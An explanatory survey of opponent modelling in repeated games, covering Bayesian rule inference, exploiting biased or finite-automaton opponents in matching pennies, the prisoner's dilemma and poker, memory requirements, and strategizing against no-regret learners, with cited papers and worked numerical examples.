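How long this takes depends on how often the rules disagree. If earlier players pressed the buttons as if by coin toss, a run of three would precede about one round in four, so the newcomer's 40 guesses would contain about ten disagreements, which is more than enough. If two rules differ only after a pattern that comes up once in 100 rounds, reaching odds of 100 to 1 takes about 260 rounds, and 40 guesses would have a two-thirds chance of containing no disagreement.

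A longer list of candidate rules also needs more data. Suppose there are a million equally likely rules, and the wrong ones agree with the true one only half the time. The true rule's probability then grows by a factor of about 1.44 per round relative to the average wrong rule's. To become 100 times as probable as all the others combined, it must gain a factor of 100 million, which takes about 50 rounds, so the newcomer's 40 guesses would not quite be enough.

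Albrecht, Crandall and Ramamoorthy prove that a modeller using this method will eventually predict as well as if it knew the true rule, provided that the opponent's rule is fixed and had a positive prior probability. The modeller may still never learn which rule is true. In one of their examples, the opponent cooperates as long as the modeller does, but after the modeller defects, it may start to defect for ever, with a probability of either 0.1 or 0.5. If the modeller defects once and the opponent then defects for ever, the odds are 5 to 1 in favour of 0.5. From then on the modeller predicts every move correctly, but the odds stay at 5 to 1 because it gets no more evidence about the probability.

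The method can break down if the opponent switches between rules. Suppose it chooses at random in each round between "always play A" and "always play B". Once it has played both moves, each rule has assigned zero probability to an observed move, so the formula is undefined. Albrecht and colleagues also consider adding the probabilities instead of multiplying them, which can handle switching but learns some fixed rules badly. If the opponent always plays A, and the other candidate plays A half the time, the true rule's probability settles at two-thirds however long the game goes on.

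### Why predicting a move is not enough

In matching pennies, a modeller that predicts the opponent's guess knows which button to press. *Winning Without Observing Payoffs* (Blum and Dutz, 2024) studies games in which the modeller would not know how to respond even to a correctly predicted move, because it sees the opponent's moves but has no table of payoffs and never learns whether it has won. The games are symmetric and zero-sum, and each round is a win, a loss or a tie. Every action beats at least one other and loses to at least one other, as in rock-paper-scissors.

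The opponent knows the payoffs but follows a deterministic, biased rule. Blum and Dutz model several biases and devise a method for beating each. The table covers four of these biases, for a game with n actions.

| Opponent | How it chooses | Rounds the modeller may fail to win | With three actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Myopic best responder | Plays what beats the modeller's last action | n + 1 | 4 |
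| Gambler's fallacy | Plays what beats the modeller's least-used action, as if that action were overdue | 3n − 1 | 8 |
| Win-stay, lose-shift | Repeats a winning action and moves to the next on a fixed list after a loss or tie | 2n² − 2n + 1 | 13 |
| Follow the leader | Plays what would have earned most against all the modeller's past actions | (3ⁿ − 1)/2 + 1, plus later prediction errors | 14, plus later errors |

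Against a myopic best responder, the modeller first plays each of the n actions once, then plays any action in round n + 1. In every round after the first, the opponent plays an action that beats the modeller's previous one, so by the end of round n + 1 the modeller has recorded a winning reply to each action. From then on, it predicts the opponent's next move by looking up the reply to its own last action, then plays the recorded reply to that move.

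In rock-paper-scissors, an opponent might always play the move that beats the modeller's previous one. If the modeller starts with rock, paper, scissors and rock, the opponent plays paper in round 2, scissors in round 3 and rock in round 4. The modeller has now seen the opponent's response to each move. Because the opponent played paper after the modeller's first rock, the modeller expects paper again in round 5, plays scissors and wins. It wins every later round in the same way.

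A more obvious method is to find a payoff table that explains all the opponent's moves so far and play the best response according to that table. Blum and Dutz show that this can fail completely. Their example has six actions (R, P, S, R′, P′ and S′). The opponent is a myopic best responder, and the modeller knows this and how the opponent breaks ties. The modeller's payoff table has some wrong entries but is consistent with every move the modeller sees.

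| Round | Opponent plays | Modeller plays | Result according to the model | Actual result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | R | S′ | Win | Tie |
| 2 | S | P′ | Win | Loss |
| 3 | P | R′ | Win | Loss |

The three rounds then repeat forever. The modeller predicts every move correctly and believes it always wins, but it loses two rounds in three and ties the other. It would discover the mistake in round 1 if it could see its payoff. The two-step method would also have worked. It takes each best response from the opponent's own play, so it would win every round from the eighth onwards.

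Halving has the same limitation, in that the modeller could eventually foresee every move and still not know how to beat the opponent. Blum and Dutz apply halving to pairs consisting of a rule and a payoff table, and it learns to predict the opponent after a limited number of mistakes. With six actions, there are about 14 million possible tables and 720 tie-breaking orders, or about ten billion pairs. The modeller would make at most 33 prediction mistakes but would have to consult all of the pairs in the first round.

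Some opponents never reveal a best response. One that always plays the same action is perfectly predictable, but its moves don't show what beats that action. Blum and Dutz also compare a myopic best responder in rock-paper-scissors with an opponent that always plays the worst response in the same game with wins and losses reversed. The two behave identically, but whatever beats one loses to the other. A modeller that never sees a payoff can't tell them apart, so it can't guarantee an average payoff above zero.

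Knowing the payoffs solves the problem for a single round, but in a repeated game a move may change what the opponent does in later rounds. *On the Power of Deception in Repeated Games* (Ahmadi, Blum and colleagues, 2026) describes a game in which the modeller chooses between a and b. Action a always earns nothing. Action b earns 1 if the opponent plays x and a much larger amount, say 10, if it plays y. The opponent plays whatever would have done best against the modeller's past actions, which is x if the modeller has mostly played b. A modeller that always best-responds to the opponent's next move therefore plays b every time and earns 1 a round. If it alternates between a and b, the opponent plays y whenever the modeller plays b, and the modeller earns 5 a round on average.

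### Moves the modeller cannot see

When the opponent's cards stay hidden, the modeller can't tell which situation a move belongs to. *Bayesian Opponent Exploitation in Imperfect-Information Games*, by Ganzfried and Sun, gives an exact method for this case and illustrates it with a very small poker game. The opponent receives a king or a jack with equal probability, and the modeller always has a queen. The opponent bets $10 or $1, and the modeller calls or folds. In their version, the modeller never sees the opponent's card, even after a call.

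Suppose the modeller's prior is equivalent to having seen the opponent bet big with 10 of 13 kings and 4 of 13 jacks. It expects the opponent to bet big with a jack 4/13 = 30.8% of the time. The opponent now makes one more big bet. If the modeller could see the card, a jack would raise this estimate to 5/14 = 35.7%, and a king would leave it at 30.8%.

The modeller can't see the card, but it can work out how likely each one is. Given the big bet, the chance of a jack is 4/(4 + 10) = 2/7, so the new estimate is

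(2/7) × (5/14) + (5/7) × (4/13) ≈ 32.2%.

The same calculation raises the estimate for kings from 76.9% to 78.1%. The next big bet then has about a 71% chance of coming from a king. Calling makes money only if that chance is below 6/11, or about 55%, so the modeller should fold.

After many hands, the exact method has to add up a term for every way the unseen cards could have been divided between kings and jacks. For 101 big bets and 100 small ones, Ganzfried and Sun's program took 19 milliseconds. But the number of terms grows exponentially with the number of possible cards and actions, and rounding problems made the program fail in many of the longer runs.

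The exact method broke even against opponents drawn from the prior, whereas equilibrium play lost about $0.375 a hand. But it did no better after 100 hands than at the start, because its success came entirely from the prior. The modeller can't distinguish some very different opponents by betting frequencies alone. An opponent that bets big with every king and no jacks makes a big bet half the time, and so does one that bets big with every jack and no kings. The modeller should fold to the first opponent's big bets and call the second's, so it needs to see some of the opponent's cards to tell which one it faces.

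Real poker reveals some cards, but existing methods can still fail to learn even a fixed strategy. They typically draw a few complete strategies at random from the prior and average them, giving more weight to those that better fit the observations. Ganzfried gives the example of a rock-paper-scissors opponent who plays rock 80% of the time. If the sampled strategies play rock 50%, 30% and 20% of the time, their average can play rock at most 50% of the time, however many rounds the modeller sees.

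Averaging can fail even when the right average exists. In Ganzfried's second example, the opponent plays each action a third of the time, which is the equal mixture of these three samples:

| Sample | Rock | Paper | Scissors | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.032 |
| 2 | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.018 |
| 3 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.030 |

As the game goes on, each sample's weight depends on an ever higher power of the product of its three probabilities. Sample 1 has the largest product, so it ends up with all the weight, and the modeller becomes certain that the opponent plays rock 20% of the time.

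Ganzfried's remedy is to find the most probable of all the strategies the opponent could be using, given the prior and the observations. He describes each strategy by the probabilities of whole sequences of actions. This makes the search a concave maximisation problem, in which any local maximum is also a global maximum, so standard methods can solve the problem efficiently.

He proves that the resulting model converges to the opponent's true strategy if that strategy is fixed and the modeller keeps playing a set of strategies that together let it tell any two opponents apart from what it observes. It must play each strategy in the set in a positive share of rounds. Playing the best response to the current model doesn't guarantee convergence, because a modeller that folds to every big bet, for example, stops seeing the cards behind those bets.

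The practical gain may be small. Ganzfried tested the methods on Kuhn poker, which has three cards and a single $1 bet, over 3,000 hands against each of 100 random opponents. By the end, the methods using ten sampled strategies were earning $0.54 to $0.56 a hand and his was earning $0.573. A player who knew each opponent's strategy would have earned $0.576. A player with a poor model can still choose the right move. If the opponent plays rock 80% of the time and the model puts it at 50%, with paper and scissors equally likely, the best response is paper in both cases.

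### Checking the model

Bayesian updating ranks the candidate models against each other, so the highest-ranked one may still be a poor model of the opponent. Albrecht and Stone suggest treating the model as a hypothesis that the observations can reject.

The simplest check is to predict rounds that were not used to choose the model. Suppose the newcomer tries a million rules on the first 20 guesses. If every rule matched each guess with a probability of one half, about 200 rules would match at least 18 of the 20. On the next 20 guesses, those rules would match only about ten each, while a true rule with 10% noise would match about 18.

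The check has to compare predictions with guesses round by round. A program that alternates between heads and tails and one that tosses a coin both name each side half the time, so overall frequencies can't distinguish them. Albrecht and Ramamoorthy (2019), in *Are You Doing What I Think You Are Doing?*, tested their method, which generates artificial moves from the model and rejects the model if the opponent's real moves fit it unusually badly by comparison. It was nearly always right about opponents that ignored the modeller's moves, except when it scored the fit by overall frequencies alone.

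A modeller that runs an ordinary test after every round will eventually reject a true model by chance. *Anytime Detection of Strategic Deviations in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) avoids this by multiplying likelihood ratios, as in the comparison of rules A and B. If rule A is true, the chance that the ratio in favour of B will ever reach 100 to 1 is at most 1%, however often the modeller checks.

Li and Huang (2026), in *Agents That Certify Their Own Exploits*, also use a test that remains valid at every round. In their poker experiments, the modeller treats a habit as exploitable only if the whole confidence interval for its frequency lies more than ten percentage points from equilibrium play. If the button program guessed heads 28 times out of 40, even an ordinary 95% interval would run from about 56% to 84%. The newcomer would need more data, because the interval must start above 60% to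 pass. Under this rule, small deviations may take a very long time to confirm, or never qualify.

A model can pass all these checks and still be wrong about situations that haven't come up. When Albrecht and Ramamoorthy tested opponents that reacted to the modeller's moves, their method usually accepted correct models but often failed to reject wrong ones. The errors were in parts of the opponent's rule that the modeller's play never triggered. Accuracy improved considerably when the modeller moved at random, because random moves triggered more of those parts.

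A more direct approach is to create situations in which the remaining candidate rules disagree. Ahmadi and colleagues outline this for opponents that respond to how often the modeller used each action in the last m rounds. The modeller plays m actions that would draw different responses from at least two candidates, then discards the candidates that predicted the wrong response. Each test is guaranteed to remove at least one rule, but possibly no more, so with m = 5 and 20 candidates the process could take about 100 rounds. If every test split the remaining candidates evenly, five tests, or 25 rounds, would be enough. Noisy rules need repeated tests, and the modeller may lose more by playing the test moves than it gains from what they reveal.

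The newcomer doesn't need to find out whether the program follows rule A or rule B, because she can beat either one by always switching buttons. Both rules predict the last button pressed unless the player has just pressed the same one three times in a row, which she will never do if she always switches. She will win an average of $0.80 a round.

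## What probing costs and how powerful the modeller must be

The newcomer could beat the button program without finding out which of two rules it followed. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, a modeller often needs to know its opponent's rule to play well. If it has seen only cooperation, it can tell grim trigger from an unconditional cooperator only by defecting, and grim trigger responds to a single defection by defecting in every later round.

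### The price of one defection

Suppose the modeller thinks the opponent follows grim trigger with probability g and otherwise always cooperates. Always cooperating earns the modeller 3 a round, while always defecting has an expected long-run average of g × 1 + (1 − g) × 4 = 4 − 3g. Defecting therefore has the higher expected average only when g is below one third.

In a game with T rounds left, starting to defect changes the modeller's expected total by

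T − 3g(T − 1)

points. With 100 rounds left, that is a gain of 40.6 points if g is 0.2 and a loss of 48.5 if g is 0.5. When g is below one third, the gain rises with the number of rounds left, so the modeller should defect at once. When g is above one third, it should wait until the last round, when a defection earns an extra point and the opponent has no time to retaliate.

Other probes lose far fewer points. Tit-for-tat cooperates in the first round and then copies the other player's previous move. A modeller that defects against it once and then cooperates again earns 4 and 0 in two rounds instead of 3 and 3, a loss of 2 points. Carmel and Markovitch (1997), in *Exploration and Adaptation in Multiagent Systems*, tested players that learn a model of their rival in the repeated prisoner's dilemma, and found that exploring the rival's behaviour could significantly improve their results.

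The loss from a probe can also depend on its timing. Ben-Porath (1991), in *Repeated Games with Finite Automata*, describes a rule that defects for ever if the other player defects in the first round. If the first defection comes later, the rule punishes it only until the other player cooperates again. The modeller therefore loses 2 points in total by testing the rule in round two, but 2 points in every later round by running the same test in round one. A modeller who has seen only mutual cooperation cannot foresee this difference.

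### Opponents with a limited number of states

Theorists usually study these costs with opponents that are finite automata, and they measure a rule's complexity by the number of states it needs. The automata are deterministic unless stated otherwise. An automaton's current state determines how it will respond to any later moves, so the modeller's best long-run plan is to lead it repeatedly through the cycle of states with the highest average payoff. Tit-for-tat has two states and three such cycles. Steady cooperation earns the modeller 3 a round, steady defection earns 1, and alternating between cooperation and defection earns 0 and 4 in turn, an average of 2.

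An automaton is strongly connected if the other player can lead it from any state to any other. Tit-for-tat has this property, but grim trigger does not, because nothing brings it back to cooperation. *Bounded Versus Unbounded Rationality* (Gilboa and Samet, 1989) shows that a player with unlimited computing power has a dominant strategy against strongly connected automata. In the long run, this one strategy earns as much against each automaton as the best response to it. Experimenting does no lasting harm, because the modeller can always lead the automaton back to the best cycle, and a finite number of poor rounds does not change the long-run average.

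Gilboa and Samet point out that the simpler player can sometimes "blackmail" the stronger one, because the stronger player will find and play the best response to whatever automaton it meets. The following three-state opponent, which starts in state 1, shows how this could work in the prisoner's dilemma.

| State | Opponent's move | Next state if the modeller cooperates | Next state if the modeller defects |
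|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Defects | 2 | 1 |
| 2 | Cooperates | 1 | 3 |
| 3 | Defects | 1 | 3 |

If the modeller always cooperates, it earns 0 and 3 in turn, an average of 1.5. If it defects whenever the opponent cooperates, it must pass through state 3 and earns 0, 4 and 0, an average of 1.33. If it always defects, it earns an average of 1. The best response is to cooperate in every round, which gives the opponent an average of 3.5. The modeller is still exploiting the opponent, but it earns less than half as much as the opponent does.

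No strategy is dominant once the opponent may also be vengeful. One automaton might punish a first-round defection for ever and another might punish first-round cooperation for ever, so any opening move is a permanent mistake against one of them. Fortnow and Whang therefore give the modeller a grace period of k rounds, where k can depend on the opponent, and compare its strategy only with others that make the same moves during those rounds. By this standard, one strategy is eventually dominant against every finite automaton. It first leads the automaton into a group of connected states that the automaton cannot leave, then applies Gilboa and Samet's method there.

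This guarantee is fairly weak. A modeller that sets off grim trigger by defecting, and earns 1 a round from then on, still satisfies it, because no strategy that began with the same defection could do better.

### A lock with a secret sequence

Probing can take many rounds even when the modeller can undo every mistake. Fortnow and Whang describe an opponent that works like a combination lock. It defects until the modeller has played a secret sequence of moves, then cooperates for as long as the modeller defects. If the modeller then cooperates, the lock closes and the modeller must enter the sequence again.

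A lock with n states can have a secret sequence of n − 1 moves. For n = 4 and the sequence cooperate, defect, defect, the automaton looks like this:

| State | Opponent's move | Next state if the modeller cooperates | Next state if the modeller defects |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (start) | Defects | 2 | 1 |
| 2 | Defects | 2 | 3 |
| 3 | Defects | 2 | 4 |
| 4 (open) | Cooperates | 1 | 4 |

There are eight possible three-move sequences. The modeller doesn't need 24 rounds to try them all, because the attempts can overlap. Writing C for cooperate and D for defect, the ten moves

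D D D C D C C C D D

contain each three-move sequence exactly once. The secret sequence is at the very end, so the lock opens after round 10. During the search the modeller earns 1 for each of its six defections and nothing for its four acts of cooperation, which is 4 points less than it would have earned by always defecting. From round 11 it earns 4 a round instead of 1, and by the end of round 12 it is 2 points ahead.

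This search is as short as possible in the worst case, because each new move completes at most one new sequence. Trying every sequence against an n-state lock takes 2ⁿ⁻¹ + n − 2 moves. Fortnow and Whang prove that for any strategy the modeller uses, there is an n-state lock against which it scores at most 1 point in each of the first 2ⁿ⁻¹ rounds. With 21 states there are 1,048,576 sequences. The modeller loses about 524,000 points in a full search and needs another 175,000 rounds with the lock open to recover them.

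The modeller may also be searching for a lock that doesn't exist, because an opponent that always defects responds exactly as a lock does before it opens. In a game of 100 rounds, searching for a four-state lock risks 4 points to gain 270, so it is worthwhile if the modeller thinks there is at least a 1.5% chance that one exists. But the modeller could not finish searching for a 21-state lock in a game of a million rounds.

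Better prediction does not solve the problem. A modeller that always defects can predict every move correctly and still earn 1 a round for ever, because the opponent will also defect every time unless the secret sequence consists only of defections. Records of other players may help more, because a modeller that has seen someone else open the lock can copy the sequence in n − 1 rounds.

### Why matching pennies is easier

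In matching pennies against a deterministic automaton, no probe can put later winnings out of reach, because the modeller can win $1 from every state. Fortnow and Whang show that a polynomial-time strategy wins every round against any finite automaton after at most a polynomial number of rounds. "Polynomial" means that the time or number of rounds grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size n, such as n³, rather than exponentially, like 2ⁿ.

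The halving algorithm would make at most 79 mistakes against a ten-state automaton, but the modeller would have to consult about 10²⁴ possible automata in the first round. Fortnow and Whang's strategy avoids listing the automata.

The main obstacle is that the modeller can neither see the automaton's state nor reset it. It therefore plays a fixed test sequence of presses and treats the automaton's responses as a label for the state it has reached. For each label, the modeller keeps a list of winning presses from that point. Whenever the label comes up again, the modeller plays the list and adds one more press. If the new press loses, the modeller records the opposite press, which would have won.

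If a press already on the list loses, two different states must have produced the same label. The modeller then adds the list to the end of the test sequence, which now distinguishes those two states, and starts again with empty lists. Ten states form 45 pairs, so this can happen at most 45 times. Once a list contains n² + 3n presses, or 130 for ten states, the modeller can find a cycle in it and play that cycle forever. A modeller that doesn't know n starts by assuming two states and doubles the number whenever the procedure fails.

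### Opponents that toss coins or run programs

These results change if the automaton can make random choices. Fortnow and Whang give an example in matching pennies with no best strategy. The automaton starts by playing heads. Each time the modeller plays heads, and so loses, the automaton has a 50% chance of moving to a state in which it keeps playing heads from then on. If the modeller plays tails before that happens, the automaton becomes unpredictable and the modeller can only break even afterwards.

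After k deliberate losses, the modeller can press tails from then on and expect to average 1 − 2⁻ᵏ dollars a round in the long run. One more deliberate loss always raises this average, but a modeller that never stops losing averages −$1, so an endless game has no best plan. A game with a known end does have one. With 100 rounds, the modeller should lose five times and then press tails, for an expected total of about $87. An opponent that can randomise can therefore reward and punish in matching pennies after all, because it can punish the modeller by becoming unpredictable.

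Deterministic opponents can also be too complex to learn. Fortnow and Whang construct a polynomial-time opponent for the prisoner's dilemma against which some strategy would earn an average payoff of 4, but no computer program can follow that strategy. The opponent plays in phases, each twice as long as the one before. In each phase it checks whether a particular program, run for a particular number of steps, would have produced the modeller's move in an earlier round. If so, it defects for the whole phase.

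If the modeller is a program, the opponent will test it again and again. By the end of each successful test, the modeller has earned at most 1 a round in about half of all the rounds played so far. Even if it earned 4 a round in the rest, its average would fall to (1 + 4)/2 = 2.5. Polynomial-time opponents are less dangerous in matching pennies, because the modeller can go through a list of all polynomial-time rules, assuming each one until it loses a round. It will eventually reach the right rule, but it may lose many rounds first if that rule is far down the list.

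Freund, Kearns and colleagues (1995), in *Efficient Algorithms for Learning to Play Repeated Games Against Computationally Bounded Adversaries*, looked for efficient methods in games like the prisoner's dilemma, where the learner's earlier moves can strongly affect how the opponent behaves later. Assuming that the opponent has a short memory makes such games easier. Masoumian and Wright (2024), in *Model Selection for Average Reward RL with Application to Utility Maximization*, study a fixed opponent that looks back m rounds, where the learner must discover m as it plays. Their method's average payoff approaches the best possible, but the payoff lost while learning grows exponentially with m, and they prove that no method can avoid this exponential growth. If each player has two moves, five rounds can unfold in 1,024 ways and ten rounds in more than a million. An n-state lock is an opponent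 of this kind, because it needs to look back only n − 1 rounds.

Their guarantee requires that the best attainable average not depend on how play began, so it does not cover grim trigger. A short memory alone doesn't rule out vengeful behaviour. Grim trigger can work by looking only at the previous round. It cooperates if both players cooperated and defects otherwise, so once it defects, it keeps defecting. Liu, Ozdaglar and colleagues (2026) make the general point in *Regret Minimization with Adaptive Opponents in Repeated Games* that players can store information about distant events in their recent moves.

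Liu and colleagues prove that if opponents can respond freely to the whole history, a learner's worst-case shortfall grows in proportion to the length of the game, so its average shortfall per round need not shrink. They therefore study opponents for whom the influence of past rounds fades quickly. In one example of their condition, if two histories share the same last nine rounds, earlier differences can change the probability of any move by only about 0.1%. The condition excludes grim trigger and deterministic locks.

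### How much memory the modeller needs

A modeller also has to store what it learns. Ben-Porath considers zero-sum games in which both players choose automata before play begins. One player may use up to n states and the other up to Q(n). He proves that if

(ln Q(n))/n → 0 as n grows,

the larger player's advantage disappears in the limit, and the value of the repeated game approaches the value of a single round. Any polynomial, such as n² or n¹⁰, satisfies this condition, so having n² states against n gains nothing in the limit.

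The smaller player can defend itself by drawing a random sequence of n moves and repeating it forever. Suppose that in matching pennies a predictor tosses a coin 1,000 times and builds an automaton that plays the results in order, over and over. Each time the sequence restarts, a modeller with a million states is in one of those states. From any given state, the modeller's chance of winning at least 60% of the next 1,000 rounds is at most e⁻²⁰, or about two in a billion. The chance that any of the million states does that well is therefore at most about one in 500.

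With enough states, the modeller can win almost every round. Ben-Porath's method lists all the n-state automata, identifies the one in use and then plays the best response to it. Makarov (2020), in *Playing odds and evens with finite automata*, shows that matching pennies, also called odds and evens, requires far fewer states. To win all but finitely many rounds against every n-state automaton, the modeller needs about 2ⁿ states, and 2ⁿ times a polynomial are enough.

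The lower bound comes from predictors that repeat a pattern of n guesses. To keep winning, the modeller's automaton must settle into a cycle that matches the pattern, and patterns that are not rotations of each other need separate cycles. For n = 3, heads-heads-tails and heads-tails-tails each need their own three-state cycle, so the modeller needs at least six states.

Makarov's upper bound is lower than Ben-Porath's because the modeller doesn't need to know the whole automaton. Once the modeller wins every round, the opponent only makes the transitions that follow its own losses, so the modeller can ignore what the opponent would do after a win. For ten states, this reduces about 10²⁴ possible automata to roughly 20,000 patterns of play. Makarov's modeller works through many copies of these patterns, moving to the next whenever it loses. He proves that some order of the copies works against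 every opponent, but his proof doesn't identify that order.

The table applies these bounds to an opponent with ten states. A memory of b bits can be in 2ᵇ states, so the last column gives the number of bits that would hold that many states.

| What the modeller knows, and the bound | States | Bits of memory |
|---|---|---|
| The rule but not its starting state, enough to win | 100 | 7 |
| Only that the opponent has ten states, minimum needed | 990 | 10 |
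| The same, enough by Makarov's construction | About 909 million | 30 |
| The same, enough by Ben-Porath's method | About 10²⁵ | 84 |

The last column also shows why the need for exponentially many states does not conflict with Fortnow and Whang's fast strategy. Their modeller is a program whose memory can grow, and each extra bit doubles the number of possible states. Storing the 1,000 coin tosses takes only 1,000 bits, which is trivial for a computer, but an automaton needs about 2¹⁰⁰⁰ states to allow for every possible result. The modeller with a million states had only about 20 bits of memory. The predictor needed even fewer, because the sequence was built into its design and it had to store only its current position in the sequence.

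A button program that applies a fixed rule to the last five presses needs at most 32 states, one for each pattern, and 32 bits are enough to record what it does after each. A lack of memory would therefore not stop the newcomer from beating it. By contrast, *Growth of Strategy Sets* shows that a player with a growing memory can guarantee the value of the game even against an opponent that remembers everything, as long as the player can recall about K log t rounds by round t, for some constant K. This memory only has to double between round 1,000 and round 1,000,000.

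### What behaviour in one setting implies for another

Assuming that an opponent has at most n states narrows what an observer should expect it to do in situations that have not come up. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (Bellot, Richens and Everitt, 2025) examines how much an observer can predict by assuming instead that the agent is competent. The agent, an AI system, chooses whatever it expects to produce the best outcome, and it correctly predicts the effects of its decisions in the setting where the observer has watched it. The observer knows the agent's goal but not its beliefs about how those effects come about. In a new setting, the agent is called weakly predictable if the observer can rule out at least one decision, and strongly predictable if the observer can rule out all but one.

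In their main example, an AI system chooses between two treatments, 0 and 1. In the observed setting, 40% of patients have a certain blood pressure. All of them recover with treatment 1, and half recover with treatment 0. Suppose doctors then give everyone a second drug that fixes their blood pressure at that level. The observer has never seen how the other 60% of patients would respond at that blood pressure, so treatment 1 may not be the better choice, even though it looks like the obvious one.

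Treatment 1's overall recovery rate would be 40% if none of those patients would recover with it, and 100% if all of them would. The corresponding range for treatment 0 is 20% to 80%. The agent might therefore believe that treatment 1 is up to 80 percentage points better or up to 40 points worse. Both beliefs fit everything it has done, so the observer cannot rule out either treatment.

The conclusion depends on how common the new situation was in the old data. If the same recovery rates applied but a share s of patients already had that blood pressure, treatment 1 would cure at least s of all patients and treatment 0 at most 1 − s/2. The observer could rule out treatment 0 if s exceeded two thirds. Bellot and colleagues prove that whenever this type of bound fails to exclude a decision, some set of beliefs consistent with the data would make that decision the best one.

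The bounds widen if the agent's beliefs about the observed setting are slightly wrong. When Bellot and colleagues allowed an error of up to 0.1 in the agent's probabilities, its possible preference for treatment 0 grew from 40 to 55 percentage points. Observing the agent in several settings can narrow the bounds. A modeller may therefore learn more from a predictor's record under varied conditions than from a longer record under the same ones.

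Bellot and colleagues show that an agent's past behaviour does not rule out any decision when the agent knows that part of its environment has changed and the observer cannot tell how. A modeller would be in a similar position if it knew only that a predictor treats informed players differently from the unsuspecting people in the predictor's record.

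## Opponents that adapt to you

The button program may also be learning to predict the newcomer. If it updates its guesses after each press, a pattern she found in the first 40 guesses may disappear once she starts to use it. But a learning procedure is also a rule, and a modeller who knows it can plan for its updates. How much the modeller can gain depends on the procedure and the game.

### Learners without regret

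A player's regret is how much more it would have earned by playing the best single action in every round, had the other side's moves stayed the same. A no-regret learner's total regret grows more slowly than the number of rounds, so its average regret per round shrinks to zero. Deng, Schneider and Sivan (2019), in *Strategizing against No-regret Learners*, work out what a modeller can earn against such a learner. Their benchmark is the Stackelberg value, the most a player can earn by committing to a strategy, possibly a random one, when the other side plays its best response to it.

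A game in *Strategic Teaching and Learning in Games* (Schipper, 2015) shows why commitment can help a player. Two firms choose how much to produce, and a larger total output lowers the price for both. The modeller's payoff is listed first.

| | Learner: small output | Learner: medium output |
|---|---|---|
| Modeller: medium output | 16, 12 | 13, 13 |
| Modeller: large output | 15, 7 | 9, 6 |

Medium output earns the modeller more whatever the learner does, and the learner's best response to it is also medium, so each earns 13 in the only Nash equilibrium. If the modeller commits to large output, the learner does better with small output (7 rather than 6), and the modeller earns 15. If the modeller instead commits to large output half the time, the learner is indifferent between small and medium, and the modeller averages 15.5 if the learner chooses small. This is the Stackelberg value, because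 with any lower share of large output the learner would switch to medium and the modeller would earn at most 13.

Deng and colleagues prove that a modeller can average arbitrarily close to the Stackelberg value against any no-regret learner, without knowing which algorithm the learner uses. They assume that none of the learner's actions is weakly dominated, so for each action, no mixture of the others always does at least as well. The modeller only has to break the learner's tie between small and medium output. If it chooses large output 51% of the time, small output earns the learner 0.02 more per round than medium. Each round of medium output then adds 0.02 to the learner's expected regret, so the share of rounds in which it chooses medium must shrink towards zero, and the modeller's average approaches 15.49. A smaller margin would bring the average closer to 15.5, but the learner might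 take longer to settle because each round of medium output would add less to its regret.

In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, whenever a no-regret learner cooperates, defecting would have earned it exactly one point more, so its regret equals the number of times it has cooperated. It must therefore defect in nearly every round of a long game, and the modeller's average score cannot stay above 1. The modeller cannot get it to cooperate steadily, as a tit-for-tat player would, because the regret calculation treats the modeller's moves as fixed.

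### Why a no-regret predictor yields little in matching pennies

In a constant-sum game, where the two payoffs always add up to the same amount, Deng and colleagues show that the modeller's long-run average against a no-regret predictor cannot exceed the Stackelberg value. In matching pennies this value is $0. The modeller presses one of the two sides at least half the time, so a predictor that always guessed that side would at least break even. A no-regret predictor does worse than that by at most its regret. The modeller wins what the predictor loses, so the modeller's average winnings cannot exceed the predictor's average regret.

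For a standard algorithm, we can put a figure on the limit. Multiplicative weights gives each action a weight that grows exponentially with the payoff the action would have earned so far, then picks actions at random in proportion to their weights. With a learning rate suited to the length of the game, its expected regret in matching pennies is at most

√(2T ln 2) dollars.

The modeller can therefore expect to win at most about $12 in 100 rounds, $118 in 10,000 rounds and $1,177 in a million. The limit per round falls from 12 cents to about a tenth of a cent.

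The modeller can collect some of this money simply by alternating between heads and tails. After each press of heads, the predictor is slightly more likely to guess heads than tails, just as the modeller is about to press tails. Over 10,000 rounds this earns about $59 on average, half the maximum. In *The Complexity of Strategizing Against No-Regret Learners*, Su and Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis (2026) use the term active surplus for such gains, which come from a learner's delayed response to changing play. They also show that the modeller hardly needs to plan ahead in a zero-sum game, because playing a best response to the learner's current probabilities in every round brings its total within the learner's regret bound of the best possible total.

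The predictor must randomise to be protected. If it always guesses the side the modeller has pressed more often, the modeller can foresee every guess and win every round. Such a predictor is not a no-regret learner, because after 10,000 rounds it would have lost $10,000, while guessing the same side every time would have lost it nothing overall.

The limit also applies to the learner's entire history, including its games with other people. Suppose the button program's record holds 90 earlier presses of heads and ten of tails, and the program is a mean-based learner, which favours whichever action would have earned the most so far. If it keeps those presses in its totals when the newcomer arrives, it will name heads in most rounds until her presses of tails have nearly made up the difference of 80. She can win most of $80 in that time, but only because the earlier players lost about as much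 while training the program. If she had to train it herself, her losses would cancel nearly all her winnings. She also couldn't exploit the earlier presses if the program started afresh with each player.

### Training a learner and then switching

Deng and colleagues show that in games that are not zero-sum, the gains from training a mean-based learner with at least three actions can outweigh the payoff given up to train it. A learner is mean-based if, whenever one action's total payoff falls behind another's by more than a small fraction of T, the number of rounds, it plays the weaker action with only a small probability. Multiplicative weights and several other common algorithms are mean-based.

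Their example uses the following game, in which the modeller chooses the row. The 0.1 replaces a payoff that, in the original, shrinks towards zero as the game gets longer.

| | Left | Middle | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top | 0, 0.1 | −2, −1 | −2, 0 |
| Bottom | 0, −1 | −2, 1 | 2, 0 |

The modeller's only positive payoff is 2, for Bottom against Right, and no commitment can take advantage of it. If the modeller commits to Bottom more than half the time, the learner prefers Middle and the modeller gets −2. If it commits to Bottom half the time or less, it averages at most 0 against any column. The Stackelberg value is therefore 0.

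Suppose the game lasts 1,000 rounds, and the modeller plays Top in the first half and Bottom in the second. To keep the arithmetic simple, the learner always plays the action with the highest total so far and chooses Left in a tie.

| Rounds | Modeller | Learner | Totals for Left, Middle and Right at the end | Modeller earns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–500 | Top | Left | 50, −500, 0 | 0 |
| 501–551 | Bottom | Left | −1, −449, 0 | 0 |
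| 552–1,000 | Bottom | Right | −450, 0, 0 | 898 |

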